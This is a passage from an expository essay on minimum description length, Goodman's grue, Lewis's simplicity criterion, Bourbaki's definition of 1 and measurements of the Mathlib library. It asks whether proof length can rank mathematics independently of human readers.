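where Ĥ is the hypothesis in the family that fits the data best. COMP measures how many different patterns of data the family can fit. To calculate it, one takes every data set that could have occurred, finds the probability it has under its own best-fitting hypothesis, adds these probabilities and takes the logarithm of the sum.

Two coin tosses illustrate this. The best-fitting coin for 00 always lands on 0 and gives 00 a probability of 1. Likewise, the best-fitting coin for 11 always lands on 1 and gives 11 a probability of 1. For 01 and 10, the best-fitting coin is fair and gives each a probability of 1/4. These four probabilities sum to 2.5, so COMP is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. A model that contains only the fair coin has a sum of 1 and a COMP of 0.

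| Data | Length under "any coin" | Length under "fair coin only" | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 + 1.3 = 1.3 bits | 2 + 0 = 2 bits | any coin |
| 01 | 2 + 1.3 = 3.3 bits | 2 + 0 = 2 bits | fair coin only |

These lengths do not depend on how one writes down a coin's bias. One statistician could record the probability of a 1 and another the square of that probability, but the best-fitting coin would give the data the same probability in either notation. Within a fixed model, refined minimum description length removes the choice of description language.

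Refined minimum description length can also detect complexity that a count of parameters would miss. Grünwald describes an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two laws that relate the physical strength of a stimulus, such as light, to its perceived strength. Stevens' law has the form y = ax^b and Fechner's has the form y = a ln(x + b), so each has two adjustable numbers. The researchers generated many samples of four data points from Fechner's law, with random noise. Stevens' law still fitted the data better in 67% of the samples, because it can take on more shapes. Refined minimum description length gives Stevens' law a higher COMP, so it chooses Fechner's when the two fit equally well.

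The method still needs someone to supply the models. With infinitely many of them, Grünwald explains, the code has to favour some over others. When one wants the best hypothesis from a very large class, one also has to divide the class into simpler and more complex parts, and the theory gives no precise guidance on how to do so. His example concerns sequences in which each bit depends on the one before it. Two numbers describe such a process, namely the chance that a 1 follows a 1 and the chance that a 0 follows a 0. There are at least two ways to pick out a simpler family with only one number:

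- Each bit ignores the previous one, as in the tosses of a biased coin.
- Each bit repeats the previous one with a fixed probability, whether that bit was a 0 or a 1.

According to Grünwald, different divisions may be equally justified and lead to different conclusions from small samples. He sees good reasons to choose the biased coin, such as its being easier to interpret, but ease of interpretation is relative to a reader. The two families are also renamings of each other. If we keep the first bit and then record only whether each later bit repeats the one before it, a sequence from the second family becomes a series of tosses of a biased coin.

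Grünwald considers this kind of arbitrariness much milder than that of crude two-part codes, and unavoidable in any method that selects a model and its parameters together. This defence is reasonable in statistics, where researchers usually have some models in mind. But a theorem prover would need a list of probability models for proofs, and choosing that list would have much the same effect as choosing a reference language.

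### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), without referring to machines. He introduced the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain time t, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before t is green, so it is also grue. The evidence available before t therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses disagree about emeralds first examined later.

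Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition is longer than that of "green" and mentions a time, since both facts depend on the language we start with. In English, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before time t, or if it is blue and no one does. Goodman adds a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the longer definition for "green", because they would have to say that green things are grue if someone examines them before t, and bleen otherwise.

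| What happens | Record in green and blue | Record in grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| Every emerald is green | green throughout | grue until t, then bleen |
| Emeralds are green until t, then blue | green until t, then blue | grue throughout |

In each language, the uniform record has the shorter description, but the two uniform records describe different events.

Grue is a renaming in Müller's sense, although neither author makes the comparison. Suppose one record uses 1 for green and 0 for blue, and another uses 1 for grue and 0 for bleen. A short program can translate either record into the other by copying every bit before t and flipping every bit from t onwards. Translating twice restores the original, so no two records have the same translation. The two languages are therefore two encodings of the same events, like the physicist's two ways of listing positions and velocities.

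The example also shows that the short-interpreter test excludes little. If t falls at about the millionth emerald, the translation program needs some 20 bits for t and a brief instruction to flip the later bits. A machine that produces its output in terms of grue would therefore pass any test with a limit of several hundred bits. This small difference between the machines is still enough to reverse the ranking of the two hypotheses, because their lengths differ only by the bits needed to state t and the change of colour.

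One can define similar words in mathematics. For example, a number could be called "prome" if it is prime and below a million, or composite and above a million. A proof checker would accept the definition, and a system could write correct proofs with it. Mathematicians would find such proofs bizarre because of their own habits and interests, not because the proofs break any rule of inference.

### A predicate that makes every theory short

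The philosopher David Lewis gave a more extreme example in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that the laws of nature are the regularities in the true theory that best combines simplicity with strength, meaning the amount of information it gives about the world. He pointed out that any theory S, however complicated, can be replaced by the single axiom "everything is F", where the predicate F applies to everything in the possible worlds where S is true and to nothing in any other world. The axiom is true in exactly the same worlds as S. Every theory can be shortened this way, so simplicity no longer rules any out.

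F does for theories what U_bad does for strings, because it puts the whole content into a primitive, where a two-part code does not count it. Lewis therefore needed to restrict the vocabulary itself, and philosophers have proposed at least three different sources for such a restriction.

### Natural properties

Lewis's own answer was that the world contains a small number of perfectly natural properties, and that a theory's simplicity should be measured only after translating the theory into terms for them. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, whatever anyone thinks or says about them. He expected physics to discover these properties. Mass and charge are the usual examples, and neither F nor grue would qualify.

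Of the three answers, only this one would make a criterion of brevity independent of people, because the world would determine the reference language. It requires assuming that some properties are objectively privileged and that scientists can find out which. Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that scientists might have no way to tell, because a theory could be simple, strong and successful in its predictions even if its vocabulary did not match the natural properties.

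Applying naturalness to a theorem prover would require the further assumption that mathematics has a natural vocabulary. Physical properties such as mass and charge do not help to decide whether "prime" should be a primitive or whether a proof should use geometric or algebraic terms. Even if such a vocabulary existed and provided a language that favours no reader, people might not be able to understand short texts written in it. An everyday word like "green" would need a very long definition in the terms of fundamental physics, and a text that was short in those terms could be extremely hard to follow.

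### Laws relative to chosen kinds

Cohen and Callender (2009), in *A Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, keep Lewis's balance of simplicity and strength but give up the search for a privileged vocabulary. On their account, one chooses a set of basic kinds and then looks for the best theory in those terms, so the laws are relative to that choice. Ecology can have laws about species and populations, and economics can have laws about prices, even if neither vocabulary is natural in Lewis's sense.

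"Everything is F" would presumably be a law relative to a vocabulary that contains only F. This is acceptable on the account because not all vocabularies are equally interesting, and nobody has a reason to investigate the world in terms of F. Once the kinds are fixed, how theories compare doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, except perhaps about how to weigh simplicity against strength.

This account accurately describes how a practical system would rank proofs. The designers would choose a formal language, and a program could then count symbols without consulting anyone. The ranking would be independent of people only in this sense, because the designers' interests would still determine the language. The account assumes less than Lewis's, only that someone has supplied the kinds, but for that reason it cannot show that a criterion of length contains no human judgement.

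### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution relies on how people have used predicates in the past. A predicate is entrenched if people have often used it to draw conclusions about new cases from cases they had already examined. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has almost none, so when the two hypotheses about emeralds conflict, Goodman rejects the one about grue. Different words for the same class of things share one record, so entrenchment is not simply a count of how often people use a word. A new term can also inherit some entrenchment from related older terms, so science can still introduce new concepts.

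Goodman did not claim that this solution is independent of people. By the same rule, a community that had always made its predictions in terms of grue would have grounds to reject green. Entrenchment also relies on past usage being a good guide to future cases, which Goodman did not try to prove from anything more basic.

For readability, however, relying on human usage is an advantage. People can usually follow terms they and others have used often, so if a language gave its shortest names to entrenched concepts, short texts would more likely be readable. A system could not construct that language from axioms and rules of inference alone, because it would need some record of what people have said or written.

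Bauwens and colleagues briefly suggest a modern measure of this kind in their discussion of statistical tests. An improbable result is stronger evidence against pure chance if it is also simple, so the test needs a measure of simplicity. They wonder whether large language models could supply one, since these models assign probabilities to texts and have learned from a huge amount of human data. They consider the human data desirable here. For example, a result should count as simple if someone had published an exact prediction of it beforehand, even if it looked random to a machine that had never seen the prediction. People would then have to agree on a language model and its training data.

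## How a library of definitions shortens mathematical proofs

A library of mathematical definitions comes close to the entrenched vocabulary that Goodman had in mind, since it records the concepts that mathematicians have found worth naming. Without a library, the descriptions of even elementary concepts become too long to write down.

### The length of the number 1

Nicolas Bourbaki was the shared pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians who set out to rebuild mathematics from a small formal language. A footnote in their book on set theory, in a chapter first published in 1956, defines the number 1 in abbreviated notation. Bourbaki suggested that the full definition would have some tens of thousands of symbols, according to *A term of length 4 523 659 424 929* (Mathias, 2002). *The ineffable name of 1* (Mathias, 1999) reports that it has 4,523,659,424,929 symbols and also needs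 1,179,618,517,981 links between symbols to make it unambiguous. The symbols alone would fill more than a million books of a thousand pages each.

The explosion comes from the way Bourbaki's language expresses "there is". In most formal languages, this phrase is a primitive. Bourbaki's language instead has an operator τ (tau), and τ_x(R) stands for some object x that satisfies the condition R, if any does. To state that there is an x satisfying R, one states that τ_x(R) satisfies R, by replacing every x in R with a copy of τ_x(R). If R has L symbols and x occurs in it k times, the result has L(k + 1) symbols.

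Nesting these phrases multiplies the growth, and the order of nesting changes the length even when the resulting statements are trivially equivalent. Mathias takes a formula R of 50 symbols in which x occurs twice and y five times. Expanding "there is a y" first gives 50 × 6 = 300 symbols, with x occurring twelve times, so expanding "there is an x" next gives 300 × 13 = 3,900 symbols. The opposite order gives 50 × 3 = 150 symbols and then 150 × 16 = 2,400, which is 1,500 fewer.

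The first edition also had a primitive symbol for the ordered pair. The 1970 edition replaced it with a definition in terms of sets, which τ copies repeatedly. A mathematician can write the number 1 with one symbol in either edition, but Solovay (1998) calculated with a short program that the change raises its length when written out in full from about 4.5 × 10^12 symbols to about 2.4 × 10^54.

The choice of definition matters as well as the choice of primitives. Mathias offers an ad hoc alternative that keeps Bourbaki's primitives but defines 1 as some set with an element x such that every element of the set equals x. This definition takes 176 symbols and 56 links, which makes it about 26 billion times shorter than the original.

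### Who pays for a definition

A library can change which of two proofs is shorter. Suppose that a proof P has 120 tokens and a proof Q of the same theorem has 150, where a token is a single word or symbol of the formal text. Q uses an 11-token step four times. If the library has a one-token name for this step, Q shrinks to 150 − 4 × 11 + 4 = 110 tokens and becomes shorter than P. But the definition takes 12 tokens, one for the name and 11 for the step. If these are counted, Q has 122 tokens and is still longer than P.

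| How the definition is counted | P | Q | Shorter proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step has no name | 120 | 150 | P |
| The name is free | 120 | 110 | Q |
| Q pays for the whole definition | 120 | 122 | P |
| Q and one other proof each pay half | 120 | 116 | Q |

The argument in each proof stays the same, and the ranking changes because the tokens are counted differently. Q ranks ahead of P whenever its share of the definition is less than 10 tokens. That share depends on how many other proofs use the same step, so the ranking depends on what else is in the collection. Free names can also favour P. A free name for a 16-token step that P uses twice would cut P to 90 tokens and put it ahead again.

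A two-part code follows the third row when there is only one proof to describe, and comes closer to the second as the collection grows. A theorem prover that starts with an existing library and counts only its own output follows the second row for every concept that mathematicians have already named, but counts the full length of any concept without a name. The system would therefore tend to produce proofs that use familiar concepts. This makes the proofs easier to read, but the preference comes from the people who wrote the library.

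Counting tokens also hides the fact that each new name in a library slightly increases the number of bits needed to pick out any of the others. Picking one name out of 32 takes 5 bits, while picking one out of 460,000 takes about 19. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) point out a similar problem in the search for proofs in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. New abstractions make proofs shorter, but they also increase the number of possible moves at each step, so a prover can't simply name everything.

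### Measuring Mathlib

Mathlib is a large, community-maintained library of formal mathematics for the language Lean. In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) used it as a stand-in for human mathematics. They argue that nested definitions can compress the mathematics people value, and that this distinguishes it from the mass of all valid deductions.

Their version dates from 17 October 2025 and has 463,719 elements, including definitions, lemmas and theorems. They built a graph in which each element points to everything its statement or proof refers to, and recorded how many times each reference occurs. About 60 pairs of elements referred to each other. Merging these removed the loops and left 463,661 elements, so every chain of references ends at the primitives, which are basic notions of Lean such as "and", the natural numbers and lists.

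Aksenov and colleagues then measured three quantities:

- The wrapped length of an element is the number of tokens in its source text, which uses the library's names.
- The unwrapped length is the number of primitives that remain after one expands every name, then every name inside those expansions, and so on.
- The depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of references from the element down to a primitive.

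One of their examples is a lemma stating that if A and B are both true, then B is true. Its statement refers to primitives three times and its proof refers to them four times, so the lemma has an unwrapped length of 7 and a depth of 1. A theorem that referred to this lemma three times and to nothing else would have an unwrapped length of 21 and a depth of 2.

The longest element in Mathlib, a theorem in algebraic geometry, has an unwrapped length of about 10^104, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The greatest depth is about 300. The general pattern appears when the medians are plotted against one another:

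| Relationship | Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unwrapped length and depth | About 1 bit per level | Each level roughly doubles the unwrapped length |
| Unwrapped length and wrapped length | About 0.4 bits per token | Each extra token multiplies the unwrapped length by about 1.3 |
| Wrapped length and depth | Roughly flat, mostly 50–120 tokens | Elements far from the primitives are about as short as those near them |

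The flat median shows how well the library works, because contributors write about as much for a result hundreds of levels up as for one near the bottom. Some elements are far shorter. One theorem, that a certain kind of smooth function is integrable, has nine tokens but an unwrapped length of 2 × 10^54, close to that of the number 1 in the 1970 edition of Bourbaki.

These curves are weaker evidence about the quality of the definitions, because steep compression shows that a library is deeply nested, and useless definitions can be deeply nested too. Suppose someone takes a statement A, defines B as "A and A", C as "B and B", and so on. Every definition has a wrapped length of three tokens, and each level slightly more than doubles the unwrapped length. This worthless library would therefore also have a flat wrapped length and a slope of about 1 bit per level. Barkeshli and colleagues use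 a similar construction, joining statements with "and" layer after layer, as an example of mathematics that nobody wants to hear about.

### How contributors choose Mathlib's definitions

Gusakov, Nelson and Watt (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, describe the selection of definitions as a long process of trial and error. Contributors write a definition, try to prove standard theorems about it, and rewrite it if the proofs are awkward. They try to balance readability, correctness and ease of use in Lean, and brevity is not a separate goal.

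Mathlib's definition of a matroid is longer than it needs to be. A matroid generalises linear independence, and one can define it by specifying either its independent sets or its bases, which are the largest independent sets. Either notion determines the other, but Mathlib's definition includes both. Gusakov and colleagues accept the redundancy because it makes both notions readily available and the many equivalent definitions of a matroid easier to relate. A program that minimised the length of this definition alone would have removed one of the two notions.

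Contributors also replace definitions that looked natural at first. Mathlib's original definition of a simple graph, from around 2020, made every object of some type (Lean's term for a kind of object) a vertex. Deleting a vertex produced a graph of a different type, and moving between the two graphs required conversions. Graph theorists delete vertices often, so this was a serious nuisance. A newer definition of a graph, which Mathlib had by May 2025, lets the vertices be any set of objects of a larger type, so a graph keeps its type when it loses a vertex. Changes like this alter the length of proofs even if the mathematical idea stays the same.

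Some of these choices have little to do with how mathematicians think. In the theory of graded rings, each element has an index, and multiplying elements adds their indices. The products (xy)z and x(yz) have the indices (i + j) + k and i + (j + k). These indices are obviously equal on paper, but Lean does not automatically treat the two products as having the same type, so it rejects even the statement that the products are equal. The contributors chose a definition that avoids the problem. They also replaced a correct but inconvenient definition in analysis with one that gives the value 0 wherever the original did not apply, so a definition may not mean exactly what its name suggests.

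The library therefore mixes human judgement about concepts with solutions to problems in the software. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, tried to separate these layers in a version from 2 February 2026, with 308,129 declarations and 8.4 million references between them. Lean itself had inserted 74.2% of the references, and these do not appear in the source code. They also compared the folders and naming scheme that people use to organise the library with groups of elements that depend closely on one another. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings, the folders and naming scheme agreed with each other at 0.71, but with the dependency groups at only 0.34.

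### What depth and token counts leave out

The depth of an element depends on how its author chose to divide up the work. Splitting a long proof into four lemmas can raise the depth and shorten the main proof, but the unwrapped length stays the same. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that depth in Mathlib reflects such choices, whereas depth in their mathematical model comes from the shortest possible description. Depth also depends on how one extracts the graph. Li and colleagues found a depth of 84 for their graph of declarations, compared with about 300, though they used different tools and a different set of elements.

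Wrapped length depends heavily on tactics, which are commands that make Lean construct part of a proof automatically. The tactic "simp", for example, simplifies an expression using facts from the library. Aksenov and colleagues count a tactic call as one token, however many references it generates. If they had counted the references instead, some elements would have had a large wrapped length but a slowly growing unwrapped length, and the exponential curve would have levelled off. They attribute this levelling off to proof automation rather than mathematical content.

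This is a reasonable choice for studying what people write, but a poor one for selecting readable proofs. Suppose one proof spells out six simplifications in 40 tokens and another replaces them all with a single call to "simp". The second is much shorter, but a reader can't see which facts it used. In the extreme case, a tactic could run a complete search for a proof, and every theorem it proved would have a one-token proof. Müller's machine U_bad similarly stored a million coin tosses behind a single bit. Counting the tactic's code toward the total length would be less effective here than counting a stored proof, because a general search program can be fairly short and its length would be spread over thousands of proofs.

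Li and colleagues note that the tactics people use, and how often they use them, vary between fields. A token count therefore probably favours fields where the automation works well, even if their arguments are no easier to follow.

Ranking proofs by unwrapped length might solve this problem, because that length doesn't change when someone adds or removes a name. In the earlier example, P would always rank ahead of Q, with a length of 120 against 150. But citing the nine-token theorem about integrability once would add about 2 × 10^54 primitives to a proof. A system that minimised unwrapped length would therefore avoid results that a trained reader already knows, and might choose a long elementary calculation over a familiar theorem.

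Unwrapped length still depends on the primitives, as Bourbaki's definition of 1 shows, and on the formal system used for the proof. The invariance constant limits how much description lengths can differ between two universal machines, but there is no such general guarantee for proof systems. Barkeshli and colleagues mention cases in which a statement is provable in two systems, but translating proofs from one to the other makes their length grow faster than any computable function.

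### Theorems that hold for any choice of names

Aksenov and colleagues can reply that part of their case does not depend on Mathlib's contributors. Besides the measurements, they prove theorems about a simplified model in which a text is a string of primitive symbols and a definition, which they call a macro, is a name for one such string. They consider two versions of the model: a free abelian monoid, where the order of the symbols does not matter, and a free monoid, where it does.

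The simplest example of the first version is tally notation, with the stroke as its only primitive. If we add names for 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, we can write each number as a collection of strokes and names. The number 999 then takes 27 symbols, nine of each kind, and no smaller number takes more. Numbers up to 999,999 take at most 54. Doubling both the permitted length and the number of kinds of symbol thus extends the range a thousandfold. In general, the gain is exponential even if the number of names grows only with the logarithm of the range.

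A denser set of names can shorten expressions even further. If every square number has a name, any whole number can be written with at most four symbols, because Lagrange proved that every whole number is the sum of at most four squares. But this requires many more names, since there are 1,000 squares up to a million and only six powers of ten from 10 to 1,000,000. Aksenov and colleagues think that human mathematics resembles the system with fewer names, because people can remember only so many definitions.

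When order matters, names shorten strings much less. With two primitives, there are 2^r strings of length r. Suppose the number of names for strings of a given length grows only polynomially with that length, for example as its square. Aksenov and colleagues count the strings that can be written with at most s symbols and find too few to cover every string whose length is a certain fixed multiple of s. Some strings therefore shrink by no more than a constant factor, whatever the choice of names.

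Mathlib fits the first version of the model better. In the second version, with polynomially many names, almost no name would be useful in defining another, so Mathlib could not be hundreds of levels deep. The same paper also argues that no library could shorten much of formal mathematics. One example is the theorem that no assignment of true and false to the variables of a given long logical formula makes it true. For typical formulas with this property, the paper predicts that the shortest proof is exponentially long under standard assumptions of complexity theory, and no system of definitions would remove the need to check the possibilities.

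These limits apply to any author of a library, human or machine, but they do not determine which names to choose. Suppose someone adds names for 1,000,001, 1,000,002 and 1,000,003 to tally notation instead of names for 10, 100 and 1,000. The number of names is the same, but 999 now takes 999 strokes. The upper limits hold for every set of names of a given density, but the exponential gain requires a well-chosen set, such as the powers of ten.

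The theorems also don't favour the sets of definitions that people find easiest. With names for 2, 4, 8 and the other powers of two, 999 takes only eight symbols, one for each 1 in its binary form, but few people would find that easier to read than the decimal number.

The model also leaves open which elements of Mathlib correspond to the powers of ten. Aksenov and colleagues do not believe that all of them do, because many are abbreviations or trivial special cases. When they kept only elements that resemble definitions, they got little compression. They suggest, among other things, having a program search for the set of a given size that minimises the total wrapped length. They regard finding the right set as a deep open problem.

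### Ratios for taste and interest

An AI system that explores formal mathematics by itself needs some way to tell which of the countless provable statements deserve attention. Aksenov and colleagues propose two ratios for this purpose:

taste = unwrapped length of statement and proof / wrapped length of statement and proof

interest = wrapped length of proof / wrapped length of statement

Suppose a theorem has a 20-token statement and a 400-token proof, which together expand to 4.2 million primitives. Its taste is 4,200,000 / 420 = 10,000 and its interest is 400 / 20 = 20. High taste means that definitions save a lot of writing in that region of mathematics, and a system could track average taste as it moves between regions. High interest means that a short statement needs a long proof. In Mathlib, deep theorems of algebraic geometry and category theory have high interest, and Aksenov and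 colleagues expect that a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem would too.

An element's taste includes credit for everything beneath it. The nine-token theorem about integrability has a taste of about 2 × 10^53, mainly because it cites results that other people worked hard to prove. The library built from "A and A" would also score extremely high, with a taste of nearly 10^30 at its hundredth level. Aksenov and colleagues warn that the ratio could push a system towards abstraction for its own sake.

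*Interest* gives a more precise counterexample and thanks the logician Sam Buss for it. For any number k, a formal system is k-consistent if it contains no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. The statement that a system is k-consistent can be very short even if k is enormous, because a few symbols can define 10^100 or far larger numbers. The logician Pavel Pudlák showed that any consistent and sufficiently rich system needs at least some constant times √k symbols to prove its own k-consistency. For k = 10^100, that is on the order of 10^50 symbols, and no library can shorten the proof below this limit.

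One can therefore make the interest ratio arbitrarily large by increasing k. Aksenov and colleagues take k from the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. They dismiss the resulting theorems as logical curiosities that few people would find interesting individually, since each belongs to a huge family of theorems that differ only in k. They are surely right, but they use human judgement to recognise the failure, and the ratio was supposed to approximate that judgement.

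Their proposed repair also accounts for how useful an element is to others. It adapts PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A walker moves through the graph of Mathlib, at each step following a reference with probability α and otherwise jumping to a random element, favoring those with high taste and interest. An element's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. If nothing else cites a theorem about k-consistency, the walker can reach it only by jumping, although most jumps could still land there if the theorem's ratio were large enough.

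Results from simpler measures suggest that usefulness to other elements can also be misleading. Li and colleagues ranked the declarations in Mathlib by how many others cite them. The rule that everything equals itself came second, with 69,580 citations, while the Chinese remainder theorem, a classic result of number theory, did not reach the top hundred. The PageRank version might avoid this by directing its jumps towards elements with high ratios, but someone has to choose α and the relative weight of taste and interest. Aksenov and colleagues expect α to need tuning so that the walker doesn't spend all its time at the axioms or at the few elements with the highest ratios.

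Barkeshli and colleagues define a similar ratio, the efficiency of a theorem, as the total length of the statements in its simplest proof divided by the length of the theorem itself. They note that efficiency depends on the body of mathematics searched for the simplest proof, so adding a lemma that makes the proof easy lowers the theorem's efficiency. They leave open whether important theorems stand out in all of formal mathematics or only in the part humans have developed, or whether they stand out for mainly social reasons.

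Researchers could test this by asking mathematicians to rate a sample of theorems and comparing the ratings with the ratios. Aksenov and colleagues say that no one has yet done such a study systematically. Until then, the evidence from Mathlib shows that its definitions compress the mathematics people have written, but not that a machine guided by high scores would find new theorems people value. If researchers also used the ratings to tune the weights, the score would no longer be independent of human judgement.

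## In what sense a code is a model of its reader

A library such as Mathlib determines how many symbols each piece of mathematics takes, and information theory can convert such lengths into probabilities. We can therefore say exactly when a language contains a model of its users. The lengths in any language are in effect a forecast of what people will say in it, and the more accurate the forecast, the shorter the material people produce.

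### From code lengths to probabilities

Suppose a sender transmits a series of items as bits, with no separators between them. The receiver can tell where each codeword ends if no codeword is the beginning of another. Codes with this property are called prefix codes. In Grünwald's example, the items a, b and c have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. If c had the codeword 01 instead, a receiver reading a 0 would not know whether it stood for a or began the codeword for c. Programs that must end with a halt statement also form a prefix code, so what follows applies to programming languages too.

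Let l(x) be the length of the codeword for x. The Kraft inequality states that in every prefix code

Σ 2^−l(x) ≤ 1.

If the receiver gets a series of fair coin tosses instead of a message, the tosses begin with the codeword for x with probability 2^−l(x), which is 1/2 for the codeword 0 and 1/4 for the codeword 10. They cannot begin with two different codewords, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The probabilities for all the codewords therefore add up to at most one, which proves the inequality.

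Short codewords are therefore scarce. A one-bit codeword uses half of the available total, and four two-bit codewords use all of it. Once the total is used up, a designer who shortens one item's codeword has to lengthen another's.

The inequality also means that the numbers q(x) = 2^−l(x) behave like probabilities. If they sum to less than one, Grünwald assigns the remainder to an imaginary outcome that never occurs. Conversely, any probability distribution P has a prefix code that gives each item x a codeword of −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Choosing code lengths is therefore nearly the same as choosing a probability distribution.

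### The price of a poor fit

Now let p(x) be the frequency with which people actually use the item x. The average length of what they say is

Σ p(x) l(x) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/q(x)) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The first term, H(p) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)), is the entropy of human usage and does not depend on the code. The second, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)), is the divergence of q from p, the average number of extra bits needed because the code's probabilities differ from those of human usage. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. Since the entropy is the same for any two languages describing the same human material, the language with the shorter average description has the smaller divergence. In this sense, a language in which human material is short is a good statistical model of that material.

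Suppose people use only four concepts, with the invented frequencies in the table.

| Concept | Share of uses | Matched code | Uniform code | Reversed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| function | 1/2 | 0 | 00 | 111 |
| set | 1/4 | 10 | 01 | 110 |
| group | 1/8 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| matroid | 1/8 | 111 | 11 | 0 |
| Average length | | 1.75 bits | 2 bits | 2.625 bits |
| Divergence | | 0 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.875 bits |

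The entropy is 1.75 bits, and the matched code achieves it. The uniform code treats all four concepts alike and averages a quarter of a bit more per use. The reversed code has the same four lengths as the matched one but assigns them to the wrong concepts, which makes it worse than using no model. But it would be ideal, also averaging 1.75 bits, for a community that talked about matroids half the time, about groups a quarter of the time, and rarely about anything else.

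Anyone who found the matched codebook could work out how often its users use each concept without hearing them speak. There are twelve ways to assign the lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 to four concepts, so specifying the right one takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits. The codebook contains this information about its users in addition to the list of concepts.

Even a randomly drawn code implies a distribution q, so the substantial claim about a language is that its q diverges little from human usage. This can be true even if its designers never thought about readers. Grünwald stresses that people can use a code without believing that its probabilities are correct.

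A good fit over a large body of material is unlikely to be luck. If a code is chosen before a fair coin generates the data, the probability that it saves more than k bits is below 2^−k, which for 20 bits is less than one in a million. A language that saves thousands of bits on human mathematics must therefore have something in common with it. Its designers may have copied human usage, or the subject matter may have shaped both the language and the usage. For example, a code with short words for small numbers would probably suit any creature that counts.

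### The witch down the street

Yudkowsky's *Occam's Razor* (2007) gives a well-known example of a language that hides what its listeners know. It discusses the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein's joke that the simplest explanation of anything is "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." The sentence is short in English because the listener already has the concept of a witch. Calling the whole sentence "Fnord!" would make the explanation even shorter, but someone would first have to tell the listener what "Fnord!" means. "Witch" saves words in the same way, except that the listener learned its meaning long ago.

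Yudkowsky's other example is lightning. Norse tribesfolk could explain it by saying that a powerful agent was angry, and anger seems simple to people because they don't see the neural circuitry behind it. Maxwell's equations, the physical laws of electricity and magnetism, take much longer to explain to a person, but a program that simulates them is far shorter than one that simulates an emotional mind.

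Kolmogorov's conditional complexity expresses the difference. If k is everything a reader already knows, then K(x|k), the conditional description length of x for that reader, is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a machine that already has k. Kolmogorov called the reduction, K(x) − K(x|k), the amount of information in k about x, as *Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* (2019) recounts. For a listener who knows people but no calculus, the reduction is large for the thunder god and small for Maxwell's equations, so the god is simpler given k even though the equations are simpler without it.

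Yudkowsky wants to judge which explanation is more likely to be true, so he regards the listener's knowledge as a distortion. A commenter in the discussion of *Occam's Razor* objects that the Norse would have done badly in life if they had measured length on a Turing machine, because their language contained useful expectations about their surroundings. On this view, the thunder god explanation fails because of the evidence against it, not because it is complex. Whoever is right about truth, a measure of readability has to take the listener's knowledge into account. A proof that is as short as possible for a reader who knows nothing may be tediously long for a mathematician, and K(x|k) measures only what remains to be explained to a reader who already knows k.

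Wallace (1993), in *How to do Inductive Inference using Information Theory*, treats the reference machine as the receiver of the message. Since the choice of machine sets the prior probabilities, he regards its design as a record of past experience. If a machine has no built-in multiplication, messages about physical quantities will keep starting with the same short routine for it, until the builder includes it in the next machine. Wallace sees ordinary nouns as the product of a similar process, in which people noticed that many of the small animals outside were alike and invented the word "cat".

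A theorem about conditional complexity makes the link between a library and its readers precise without any probabilities. Let h be a large body of human mathematical writing and k a library. *Information Distance* (2010) explains that, apart from a logarithmic error term, information of this kind is the same in both directions:

K(h) − K(h|k) ≈ K(k) − K(k|h).

If having the library shortens a description of the writing by a million bits, then having the writing would shorten a description of the library by about as much. The library therefore contains about a million bits of information about what people have written, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose.

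An engineer may not be able to find those bits and remove them. *Information Distance* distinguishes the information two objects have about each other from their common information, which must be a separate string that is easy to compute from either object. Two objects can have a great deal of information about each other even when almost none of it can be extracted as such a string. There may therefore be no way to list the "human parts" of a library, even if the library as a whole fits human writing closely.

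### What a language can contain about its readers

So far, "the reader" has covered several kinds of fact, and a language can contain some of them without the others:

- Which concepts people name, and how often they use them. In the four-concept example, this is all that the matched code contains.
- What readers already know. If a library includes the Chinese remainder theorem, a proof can cite it in a few symbols, which suits readers who have learned the theorem and leaves others to look it up.
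- How readers reason and make mistakes. This includes how many assumptions they can keep in mind, which steps they skip, and which invalid arguments they tend to find convincing.

A library can supply both names and background knowledge without describing how people reason. For example, people sometimes infer from "every lock has a key that opens it" that one key opens every lock. A library can define locks and keys and contain every theorem about them without recording that anyone makes this mistake. The rules of inference don't record it either, since they only specify which steps are valid.

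An actual library may nevertheless contain traces of how its contributors think. Li and colleagues observe that a declaration in Mathlib may be cited any number of times, but each proof relies on a limited number of premises, which they attribute to limits on the complexity people can handle. The choice of tactics, which varies between fields, is another trace. Both come mainly from the proofs. A designer who wanted to keep them out could supply only definitions and theorem statements, since a prover can cite a theorem without seeing its proof. Leaving out the proofs would remove a large part of the record, because according to Li and colleagues, 43.9% of the dependencies in Mathlib occur only in proofs.

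### An estimate in bits

By the invariance theorem, no item can be more than B bits shorter in the human language than in a neutral one, where B is the length of an interpreter for the human language, including its library. The same limit applies to a whole collection described as one string, since the description needs to include the library only once. But B greatly overstates how much information about people the human language contains, because most of a mathematical library is mathematics.

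Proofs are the clearest case. Given a statement and the rules of inference, a program with unlimited time could find a proof by searching, so the text of the proof adds almost no information beyond which proof the contributors chose. People contribute mainly by deciding which definitions and results to include.

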